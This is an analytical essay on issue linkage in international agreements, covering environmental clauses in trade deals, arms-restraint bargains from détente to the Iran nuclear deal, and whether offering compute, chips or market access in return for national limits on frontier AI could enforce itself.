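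Someone also has to notice a breach and press for action. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee studied the positions of 32 American environmental groups on trade deals from 2002 to 2023. Groups with close ties to international environmental organisations were more likely to support linking trade to the environment. Lee argues that these ties help groups learn about violations and give them allies in demanding enforcement. The Sierra Club, which had fewer such ties, tended to oppose the deals even when the environmental rules were legally enforceable.

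### Broader studies of clauses and treaties

Evidence on the EU's agreements is less encouraging. *Evaluation of the impact of EU's agreements on key environmental aspects* (2025), which consultants prepared for the European Commission, examined eight partner countries, mostly through documents, interviews and case studies. Nearly all of the countries had ratified the main environmental treaties before their trade agreements took effect, so the clauses requiring ratification could add little. The consultants could not attribute differences in compliance to the trade agreements. They found closer cooperation between regulators, and they think the agreement with Viet Nam encouraged it to sign a separate deal on legal timber. Both benefits came from regular contact, not from a threat to withdraw trade.

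World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports a statistical comparison covering environmental outcomes, labour standards and civil rights, which found few significant effects. For enforceable provisions, the only significant change was a decline in workers' representation under agreements that did not involve the EU. This need not contradict the forest results, because the effect of a clause on one measurable problem may not show up in a study that covers many kinds of provision and uses broad national indicators.

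In a 2009 article, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel looked for the reverse linkage, from environmental treaties to international exchange. They found that pairs of countries with more environmental treaties in common tended to hold more of each other's financial assets. Their model offers two explanations. A government that joins costly environmental treaties may care more about the future, which also makes it a safer borrower. Or a government may repay its debts partly because a default would damage its environmental cooperation with the lender's country.

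This is enforcement linkage only if governments repay their debts because they fear damaging environmental cooperation. If patient governments tend both to sign environmental treaties and to repay, signing is a sign of trustworthiness but doesn't make a government more trustworthy. Rose and Spiegel's data compare countries at roughly one point in time, and both explanations predict the same pattern. A better test would be to follow governments that defaulted and check whether their environmental partners then stopped cooperating with them.

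### Who pays for the link?

Even a labour or environmental clause that works can harm countries outside the agreement. Conconi summarises a 2007 model by Limão in which a large country gives a small one lower tariffs in return for better labour or environmental standards. The offer is worth more when everyone else pays a high tariff. If the general tariff is 10 per cent and the partner pays nothing, losing the preference would raise the partner's tariff by 10 percentage points. If the large country cuts the general tariff to 4 per cent, losing the preference would raise it by only 4 points. A government that uses preferences to buy standards therefore has a reason to keep its general tariffs high, which harms its own consumers and exporters in other countries.

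In a separate study of American tariffs, Limão found that the United States made smaller general cuts on goods it was already importing under preferential deals. Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found the opposite in Latin America, where preferences led countries in free trade areas to lower their tariffs on outsiders. The two results may be compatible, because Latin American governments were mainly exchanging market access with each other and had less need to protect the value of a preference.

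Poorer countries have long objected that environmental clauses are an excuse for protectionism, and Poland's case against the Mercosur deal shows why. Poland argued that imports grown with chemicals banned in the EU would threaten health and the environment, and also that cheaper imports would reduce Polish and other European farmers' incomes. The Court's vice-president found that Poland had not provided enough evidence of serious and irreparable harm on either point, and noted that the imports must already meet EU food safety rules.

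WTO law lets governments restrict trade to protect health or conserve natural resources, but not as a "disguised restriction" on trade. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled on an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. They accepted the ban's purpose but found that the United States had discriminated between exporters. The United States changed how it applied the ban, which then survived a second challenge in 2001. Defenders of environmental clauses also argue that a government may want such a clause because it makes the government's reforms harder for a successor to abandon.

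Neither reply deals with the complaint about fairness. Perez describes developing countries' argument that emissions limits would deny them the route rich countries took out of poverty. The forest results partly support this, since the clauses had most of their effect in tropical developing countries and slowed the growth of farm exports. Total farm output still appeared to rise, so these countries kept some of the gains from trade, but they bore costs to protect forests that also benefit the rest of the world. The Montreal Protocol addresses the complaint directly by giving poorer members longer deadlines and paying them for some of what they give up.

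## What have bargains between arms restraint and trade or aid achieved?

Governments have seldom withdrawn trade over a broken environmental promise. In bargains over weapons they have cut off fuel, credits and market access several times, so these cases offer better evidence of what happens when someone carries out the threat. Five well-known ones differ in what the parties exchanged and how the exchange ended:

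| Bargain | Restraint | Reward | How a breach could come to light | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet trade agreement, 1972 | Moderation abroad, later also freer emigration | Ordinary tariffs, credits | Visa counts | Soviet Union, 1975 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | No nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear technology | Inspections | Still in force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
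| Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994 | Freeze on plutonium production | Fuel oil, two reactors | Inspectors at the frozen sites | Disputed; it collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Libya's disarmament, 2003 | Surrender of weapons programmes | End of sanctions | Inspections, removal of equipment | Nobody formally, but NATO attacked Libya in 2011 |
| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Limits on enriching uranium | Relief from sanctions | Continuous monitoring | United States, 2018 |

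### Trade and emigration under détente

Détente was the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. President Nixon insisted on linking better relations to other issues, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. His adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that trade and credits would give Moscow something to lose if it caused trouble in the Middle East, Vietnam or the arms talks. But the two governments never wrote down which Soviet actions would end which benefits, so Soviet leaders could not work out what they would lose by any particular breach.

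The trade agreement of October 1972 was more precise. The United States promised to charge Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries, and the Soviet Union promised to repay $722 million of wartime debt by 2001. Most of the repayments depended on the tariff cut, so Moscow could withhold them if Washington did not lower its tariffs.

Congress had to approve the tariff cut, and Senator Henry Jackson saw a chance to add a condition. The Soviet Union had just imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews. The Jackson–Vanik amendment denied ordinary tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

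Kissinger and Jackson tried to rescue the deal in October 1974 by exchanging letters, which are preserved with the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*. Kissinger wrote that Moscow had given assurances that it would not punish people for applying to leave. Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum standard of compliance. The White House then announced that the Soviet assurances contained no specific numbers. The parties had therefore not agreed on how many visas would be enough, even though visas are easy to count.

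Congress also reduced the reward with a separate bill that limited the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, to $300 million in loans to the Soviet Union over four years. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin (1974), says he told Kissinger that $75 million a year was next to nothing for two such large countries. By his account, Kissinger admitted that the administration had concentrated on the emigration clause and neglected the credit bill.

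The Soviet Union would thus have had to give up more than it had agreed to in 1972 and receive less in return. The president could waive the amendment for only 18 months at first, so even the smaller reward was uncertain. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the trade agreement into force. According to a draft American announcement in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Moscow objected that the 1972 agreement had promised an unconditional end to trade discrimination and that the new law interfered in Soviet domestic affairs. It also stopped repaying the wartime debt, after paying $48 million.

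Jackson gave a different explanation, telling reporters that Moscow had wanted billions of dollars for Siberian oil and gas and had pulled out because of the limits on credit, according to the news agency JTA. Dobrynin complained about both the credit limits and the interference, and Congress imposed both within weeks, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

People also disagree about whether the amendment helped the emigrants. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975. The number rose to 51,320 in 1979 and fell below 22,000 in 1980, by JTA's figures. Supporters credit the amendment with the release of tens of thousands of people. Nixon thought Soviet leaders would have conceded more in private. Perkovich (1988), in *U.S. Can Aid Soviet Jews by Lifting a Dubious Law*, argued for dropping the condition.

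Emigration may have risen in the late 1970s because Soviet leaders hoped to win ordinary tariffs and credits, which they did not have at the time and so could not fear losing. They also wanted the Senate to approve a new treaty limiting nuclear missiles. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter shelved the treaty, and emigration fell as the prospect of a reward faded. However, a general improvement in relations followed by a general deterioration would have produced the same pattern.

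The trade agreement failed, but both governments kept their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Either side could enforce that treaty by building more weapons in response to a breach, and nobody had made it depend on tariffs.

Carter did try a linked punishment after the invasion, by blocking about 17 million tonnes of grain sales. The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and others instead, American farmers complained, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981 with Soviet troops still in Afghanistan. The embargo failed both tests that a linked threat has to pass, because it did not hurt the Soviet Union enough and the United States was not willing to keep it up.

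### Civilian technology in return for renouncing weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a form of participation linkage. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, and in return they can share in civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 promised to pursue disarmament. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

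This reward can make cheating easier. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb needs around 90, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half of the work of enriching it to bomb grade. Reactors also produce plutonium, the other material for bombs.

India, which was outside the treaty, showed the danger of supplying nuclear aid. Canada had supplied it with a research reactor, and the United States had provided heavy water to run it, both for peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India already had the reactor.

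Civilian nuclear technology raises the gain from cheating because it makes a weapon quicker and cheaper to build. It can also raise the loss from punishment if the country comes to depend on foreign fuel, parts and finance. South Korea had this kind of dependence when it arranged in the 1970s to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a South Korean power reactor and hinted that the two countries' security relationship would suffer. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

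Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid does more to encourage weapons programmes or to restrain them. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. He argued that these programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. The two studies measure different things, and the kind of technology also matters. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel leaves its owner dependent on the supplier, while an enrichment plant reduces that dependence.

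The treaty's reward also has gaps. A member can withdraw with three months' notice, and the treaty does not require it to return what it has learned or built. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell civilian technology to India, which had tested weapons and never joined, so exclusion from that trade no longer looked permanent. Detection was weak for the first two decades because inspectors mostly checked the sites that members had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large secret programme.

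Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty credit it for this. Sceptics reply that most members would not have built a bomb anyway, because they never wanted one or relied on an ally that had one.

### Paying North Korea for a freeze

The timing of a reward matters as much as its size. Suppose that restraint costs one government 2 a year and that another government pays it 3 a year in return. The recipient nets 1 every year if it complies, whereas if it cheats it keeps that year's 3 and gets nothing afterwards. It will therefore comply if its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. At a δ of 0.8, the stream of payments is worth 15 at the start. But if the other government pays the 15 then, the recipient has no future payments to lose and will abandon its restraint however patient it is.

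The negotiators of the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, tried to avoid this problem by having each side hold something back until the end. North Korea froze operations at a small reactor and at the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. North Korea would receive the key nuclear parts only after inspectors had accounted for its past plutonium production, and would finish dismantling the old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

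The schedule soon slipped. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and the oil often arrived late. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was buying enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors at the frozen sites could confirm that the plutonium plants were idle, but they could not detect enrichment work elsewhere.

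In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence of the enrichment programme, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments the following month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. The country tested its first bomb in 2006.

Critics of the agreement think that North Korea took the oil while it worked on a second route to the bomb. Defenders point out that the freeze held for eight years and probably prevented the production of enough plutonium for dozens of weapons. They think the United States failed to keep its own promises on time, then ended a working freeze over a programme that was still far from producing anything.

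Later evidence partly supports both sides. In 2007 American intelligence officials said they were less sure that the enrichment programme had continued, which raised the possibility that the punishment had been partly mistaken. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. The programme was real, but the visit could not establish how advanced it had been in 2002.

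Whichever side was right about the breach, stopping the oil was a poorly suited punishment. The oil had cost the United States about $400 million in total, a small loss for a government that wanted a bomb. Stopping it also removed one of North Korea's few remaining reasons to keep the plutonium frozen. A milder response, such as delaying the reactors, would have left North Korea with more to lose, but would also have let it keep receiving oil while it cheated.

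### Libya's irreversible disarmament

The restrained government also takes a risk if it makes all its concessions at the start, because the other side can then withdraw the trade or aid without losing anything it has gained. Libya guarded against this when it offered families $10 million for each person killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It would pay $4 million when the United Nations lifted its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya paid the first two instalments but withheld the third when the removal came late, and the families received it only after a wider settlement in 2008.

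In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. American aircraft began carrying nuclear equipment and documents to Tennessee the next month. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004. It could have restored them if Libya had cheated, but Libya could not easily have recovered its centrifuges if the United States had broken the deal.

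The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi later complained that he had received too little for disarming. By November 2009 his government had little left to withhold except its last highly enriched uranium, about five kilograms. It delayed the uranium's removal that month but allowed it a month later. During an uprising in 2011, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces under UN authority to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October.

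In 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had tricked Libya into disarming. Yet Britain and the United States had not promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt, and his nuclear programme had been years from producing a weapon. Other governments could reasonably conclude that sanctions relief does not keep them safe. Trade benefits can't make up for the loss of weapons that a government expects to keep it in power.

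Observers also disagree about why Libya decided to disarm in 2003. Officials in the Bush administration stressed the invasion of Iraq that March and the seizure in October of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Others point out that Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when it wanted relief from sanctions and had no invasion to fear. If fear of attack decided the matter, Libya is mainly a case of coercion. If Libya wanted trade and investment, it is a case of linkage that produced disarmament but left one side with almost no way to enforce the exchange.

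### Sanctions relief for Iran

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. Under it, Iran reduced its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104. It also poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. But it kept its scientists and the right to enrich uranium, so it could expand the programme again if the sanctions relief it received in return stopped.

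American officials estimated that Iran would now need a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. Inspectors watched the declared plants continuously, so the other parties would probably discover a rush for the bomb there long before it succeeded. In Fearon's terms, the agreement made the detection lag short compared with the time a cheat would need to gain anything.

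Iran had to cut back its nuclear program first, and the other parties lifted the sanctions only after inspectors confirmed the cuts in January 2016. They also arranged for the UN sanctions to "snap back" if any party complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not shield Iran from the return of UN sanctions.

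The negotiators had prepared much better for a breach by Iran than for an American withdrawal. The Senate had not approved the agreement as a treaty, and the president suspended many American sanctions through waivers that he had to keep renewing. President Trump stopped renewing them in May 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

The European governments wanted Iran to keep its reward but could not deliver it. The United States threatened to penalise foreign companies that did business with Iran, and most European firms chose the American market. A European payment channel set up to avoid the sanctions completed only one transaction. The United States could therefore take away most of a benefit that seven parties had promised.

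Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, apparently hoping that Europe would compensate it, and then exceeded them in steps. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, and the UN sanctions returned in September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

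Defenders of the nuclear agreement with Iran say it worked until the United States broke it. Critics reply that its main limits would have expired after 10 to 15 years, and that Iran gained access at the outset to tens of billions of dollars in frozen assets, which nobody could take back. They also object that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran's compliance from 2016 to 2019 shows that it would accept the limits in exchange for relief, or even for the hope of it, but not what it would have done once the limits expired.

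Two weeks after the withdrawal, the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed 12 demands for a new agreement, including an end to all enrichment, to nuclear-capable missiles and to support for the armed groups. As with emigration in 1974, the United States asked for more in return for a reward it had already promised. Even if each added demand was reasonable by itself, a government that has made concessions for a benefit and is then told to make more has good reason to doubt that the second set would be the last.

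### Evidence on reaching agreements

The famous cases are too few to show whether linkage usually helps, and people remember them partly because they went wrong. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Poast looked for more systematic evidence in European military alliances. Existing data covered only successful negotiations, so he searched diplomatic histories for failed ones. He then matched talks in which someone offered trade cooperation with similar talks in which nobody did.

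Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points. However, historians may have overlooked some offers made in failed talks, which would make offers look more successful than they were. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, allows for this and puts the effect at no more than 23 points.

Even that figure rests on only 12 negotiations that involved a trade offer. The data contain 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 succeeded. For the years before 1860, when many governments distrusted free trade as a British scheme, Poast estimates that an offer reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that this sample is very small. A negative effect at least makes sense, because offering a government a benefit it does not want can't win its consent.

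Governments may also offer trade mainly when a deal is already close. Poast matched negotiations on army size, shared borders and similar facts, which may not show how close the parties were to a deal. According to an ISSF roundtable, he argues in his later book that alliance talks succeed when the parties have compatible war plans and lack attractive alternatives. If governments with compatible plans are also readier to offer trade, the offers would seem to produce agreements that the plans made possible.

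Britain and Japan were allies from 1902 to 1923. Davis (2008), in *Linkage Diplomacy*, finds that Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance. Competition between British and Japanese firms limited how much Britain could give. When business interests gained influence over the tariff talks, Britain reversed the linkage and used the alliance to obtain trade concessions.

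Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, accepts only the years from 1907 to 1911 as a real case of linkage, because Britain and Japan had until then wanted the alliance for its own sake. When Japan planned to raise its tariffs, the British ambassador warned the Japanese prime minister that this was making the alliance unpopular just before it was due for renewal. Japan then softened the plan. Davis concludes that Britain risked the alliance for the sake of tariffs, while Musgrave thinks the warning may have saved it. Daniels, Hunter and colleagues (2003), in *Studies in the Anglo-Japanese alliance (1902-1923)*, treat economic factors as secondary in the alliance's formation, which fits Musgrave's view of the early years.

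Musgrave also describes a bargain that was largely enforced by the order of delivery. In 1969 Nixon agreed to return the island of Okinawa to Japan, and Prime Minister Sato privately agreed to limit Japanese textile exports. Sato then met opposition at home and could not deliver. Nixon still held Okinawa, so he did not have to find another threat. He kept the two issues linked and set a deadline of 15 October 1971. Japan signed the textile agreement that day, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa less than four weeks later.

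The same administration refused to link textiles to security in its talks with Taiwan, although it had similar leverage there. Nixon was secretly preparing to open relations with mainland China and did not want a quarrel over Taiwan's defence to interfere. A government may therefore decline to use a link that would work if the threat would endanger something it values more.

### Evidence on keeping agreements

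These alliance studies all concern whether governments reach a deal. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines whether they keep it, using the alliances of buffer states. Buffer states, such as Poland between the world wars, lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. Their allies are often tempted to abandon them because defending them is dangerous. Poast found that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer violations by their allies than other buffer states did. They also suffered fewer attacks by third parties and were less likely to lose their territory to an invader.

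He argues that if linkage helps in such a hard case, it should help almost anywhere. The pooled constraint is a reason to doubt this. A trade clause adds nothing where an alliance would hold anyway, so linkage may help most with buffer states.

An ally that adds a trade clause may already care more about the buffer state, and might have defended it without the clause. Governments also choose their promises carefully. Two in five of the negotiations in Poast's data failed, and he suggests that this selectiveness helps explain why governments that sign usually keep their promises.

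These findings may not carry over to arms restraint, because the trade clause in an alliance partly enforces itself. If an enemy conquers the buffer state, the ally loses the trade without anyone deciding to punish it. In the bargains with North Korea and Iran, a government had to decide when to withdraw the reward. The United States withdrew it from North Korea in 2002 over a breach outside the frozen sites, and from Iran in 2018 while inspectors were reporting compliance.

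## Would an exchange of AI restraint for compute, markets or technology enforce itself?

Companies train the most capable AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few countries can make. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC produced 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. The United States and its allies could therefore offer another government access to computing power (compute) in return for limits on the AI it develops, and withdraw that access if the government broke the limits. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) builds a proposal on this idea and compares AI chips with the highly enriched uranium that nuclear agreements control.

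### What each proposal makes conditional

O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, suggests a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their most capable ("frontier") AI systems to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous systems and the chips behind them away from non-members. A member that failed to regulate would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. The shared benefits could include cheap use of AI models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a government might leave the club and keep the chips and model weights it had received. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.)

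*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies mainly on market access for enforcement. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. One version of the standards would require a country to license large training runs, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. Participating governments would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict a certified country's military systems.

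Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Each government would normally prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a breach, but under this rule a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. If a large market left, however, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

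*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified that country's regulation of frontier AI.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and restricts research that would make training more efficient. Only members could own or operate AI chips that, unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence.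 For a smaller country, this is participation linkage, because joining gives it access to chips. The United States and China would mainly get each other's restraint, which is an exchange on a single issue.

Such an exchange may have little to enforce it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a similar limit agreed by China and the NATO countries. He thinks the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, unless each side could shut down the other's chips. He recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a large AI data centre. If the treaty also promised access to chips, deliveries would have to stop when a country gave notice. Otherwise the country could stockpile chips for four months before breaking the limit.

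No government has set up any of these arrangements, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs doesn't exist. The closest any government came was the American AI diffusion rule of January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access to chips, gave arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia none, and put most of the world in between. It sorted countries largely by their relations with Washington, so China could not have earned chips by restraining its AI. The chip designer Nvidia opposed the rule, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

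Opponents of these exchanges have different concerns. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), some American security officials and analysts think the risks of letting powerful AI spread beyond a few close allies outweigh the benefits of exporting more. They would presumably object to O'Keefe's benefit-sharing. Poorer countries may prefer Chinese technology that comes with fewer conditions. Countries with leading AI companies worry that inspectors will learn their secrets, while other countries worry that the leading ones will write all the rules.

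The draft treaty also draws objections because it would track researchers and could halt progress for decades. Some AI companies hope that AI will soon do much of the work of making AI safe, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to do this work or too untrustworthy to be given it.

### When restraint is worth keeping

The basic exchange works like the one-sided favours that countries A and B traded. If a government loses 2 a period from restraint and gains 5 from access to foreign compute, it complies when δ is at least 2/5, or 0.4. Otherwise it breaks out, meaning it starts the AI development it promised to forgo.

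This assumes the supplier can take everything back. If the supplier has sold chips outright, the country keeps them after the breach and can switch them all to the forbidden work. Suppose that switch adds 3 to the gain from breaking out. The threshold becomes (2 + 3)/(5 + 3), or about 0.63.

Domestic chips also weaken the exchange, by making foreign access less valuable. If a country can make enough of its own chips to cut the value of that access from 5 to 3, complying is worth only 1 a period, and the threshold is 2/3.

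| | Payoff per period if it complies | Payoff when it breaks out | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier can withdraw all access | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Delivered chips add 3 to the gain | 3 | 8 | 0.63 |
| Domestic chips cut the value of access to 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |

All these figures assume that a country gains nothing from the breach once it has lost access. But it might have built a system that keeps it ahead of its rivals. If that lead is worth L in every later period, the critical discount factor is 2/(5 − L), which is 0.5 when L is 1 and 0.67 when L is 2. When L is 3, the lead is worth as much as continued cooperation, and no δ below 1 is high enough. Above 3, a more patient government has more reason to breach, because it gives more weight to the future value of the lead.

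A large lead that fades is less of a problem. Suppose it is worth 6 a period, twice the payoff from cooperation. If it lasts one period after the breach, a δ of 0.67 is enough to deter breaking out. If it lasts three, it takes a δ of about 0.83.

National leads in AI have been short so far. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. However, they also think that AI systems able to do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A government that expected this might believe that whoever breaks out first will stay ahead for good. Offers of chips and market access could not then persuade it to hold back, even if the belief was wrong.

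The supplier must also gain from keeping its promise. If providing access lowers its payoff by 1 a period and the other country's restraint is worth 4 to it, a δ of only 0.25 is enough. A supplier that fears a rival's AI may even welcome a reason to cut off the rival's chips. This makes the threat easy to believe, unlike many linked punishments, which hurt the country that imposes them. But it also gives the recipient reason to fear losing access while complying, as Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018. If chip exports are very profitable, the supplier may instead overlook a breach to keep selling.

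### Chips, remote computing, markets and models

A good reward is one that the supplier can end quickly, that doesn't help the recipient break its promise, and that the recipient can't easily get elsewhere. None of the main candidates does well on all three.

| Reward | Speed of withdrawal | Help to restricted AI work | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Slow: only new deliveries stop | Large | Domestic or smuggled chips |
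| Remote computing | Almost immediate | Large, but the provider can limit it | Other providers, own data centres |
| Market access | Weeks or months | Small and indirect | Few for a large market |
| Copies of models, research results | Impossible | Large | Openly released models and papers |
| Use of a model on the owner's servers | Almost immediate | Small to moderate | Rival models |

Remote computing lets a country use chips that stay in the supplier's data centres. The supplier can see how much each customer uses, refuse very large training runs, and cut off a customer that breaks the rules. In the model, this avoids the extra gain from delivered chips and brings the threshold back to 0.4. But the recipient has good reason to dislike the arrangement, because its hospitals and companies might depend on computers that a foreign government could switch off.

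Hardware controls might give exported chips some of the same advantage. Finke mentions proposals for treaty parties to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any party could halt AI development by withholding its key. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would resist a determined, well-funded government.

Market access doesn't give the recipient the means to break out, although export earnings could help pay for a breakout. Aviation has long used a version of this reward. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards. If a country doesn't, the regulator can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. That threat is credible because unsafe aircraft endanger passengers and people in the United States. Refusing a car designed with an uncertified AI system would protect the importing country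 much less directly, and customs officers couldn't tell by looking at the car whether such a system had been used.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance are the most likely to work. Trade and finance treaties may succeed partly because governments already want to cooperate on those subjects, and that advantage would not carry over to limits on AI.

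Of the possible benefits O'Keefe lists, subsidised use of a model on the supplier's servers is safer to offer than a copy of its weights, because the supplier can later cut off access. The supplier can also stop future cash payments, but a government can use the cash it has already received to buy chips from someone else.

### How far Chinese chips can replace American ones

China has the strongest reason to develop substitutes, because American export controls already limit what it can buy. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts it at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity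 of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

A shortage of buildings or electricity doesn't explain a gap this large. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. The gap in chips is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

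High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is one of the main bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory supply to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so Huawei would close the gap in total computing power much more slowly than the gap in memory supply.

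China has made more visible progress on running finished models on Chinese chips than on the more ambitious goal of training leading models on them. In December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), these chips were already handling substantial customer traffic and generating each response at about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The code also supports Nvidia's chips, which makes it easier to switch between suppliers.

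Training on Chinese chips seems possible but difficult. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models without foreign hardware.

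Foreign compute is still worth a great deal to China, but its value for running models is probably falling each year. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs, and predicts that the company will rely mainly on Huawei's systems by 2028 or even 2027.

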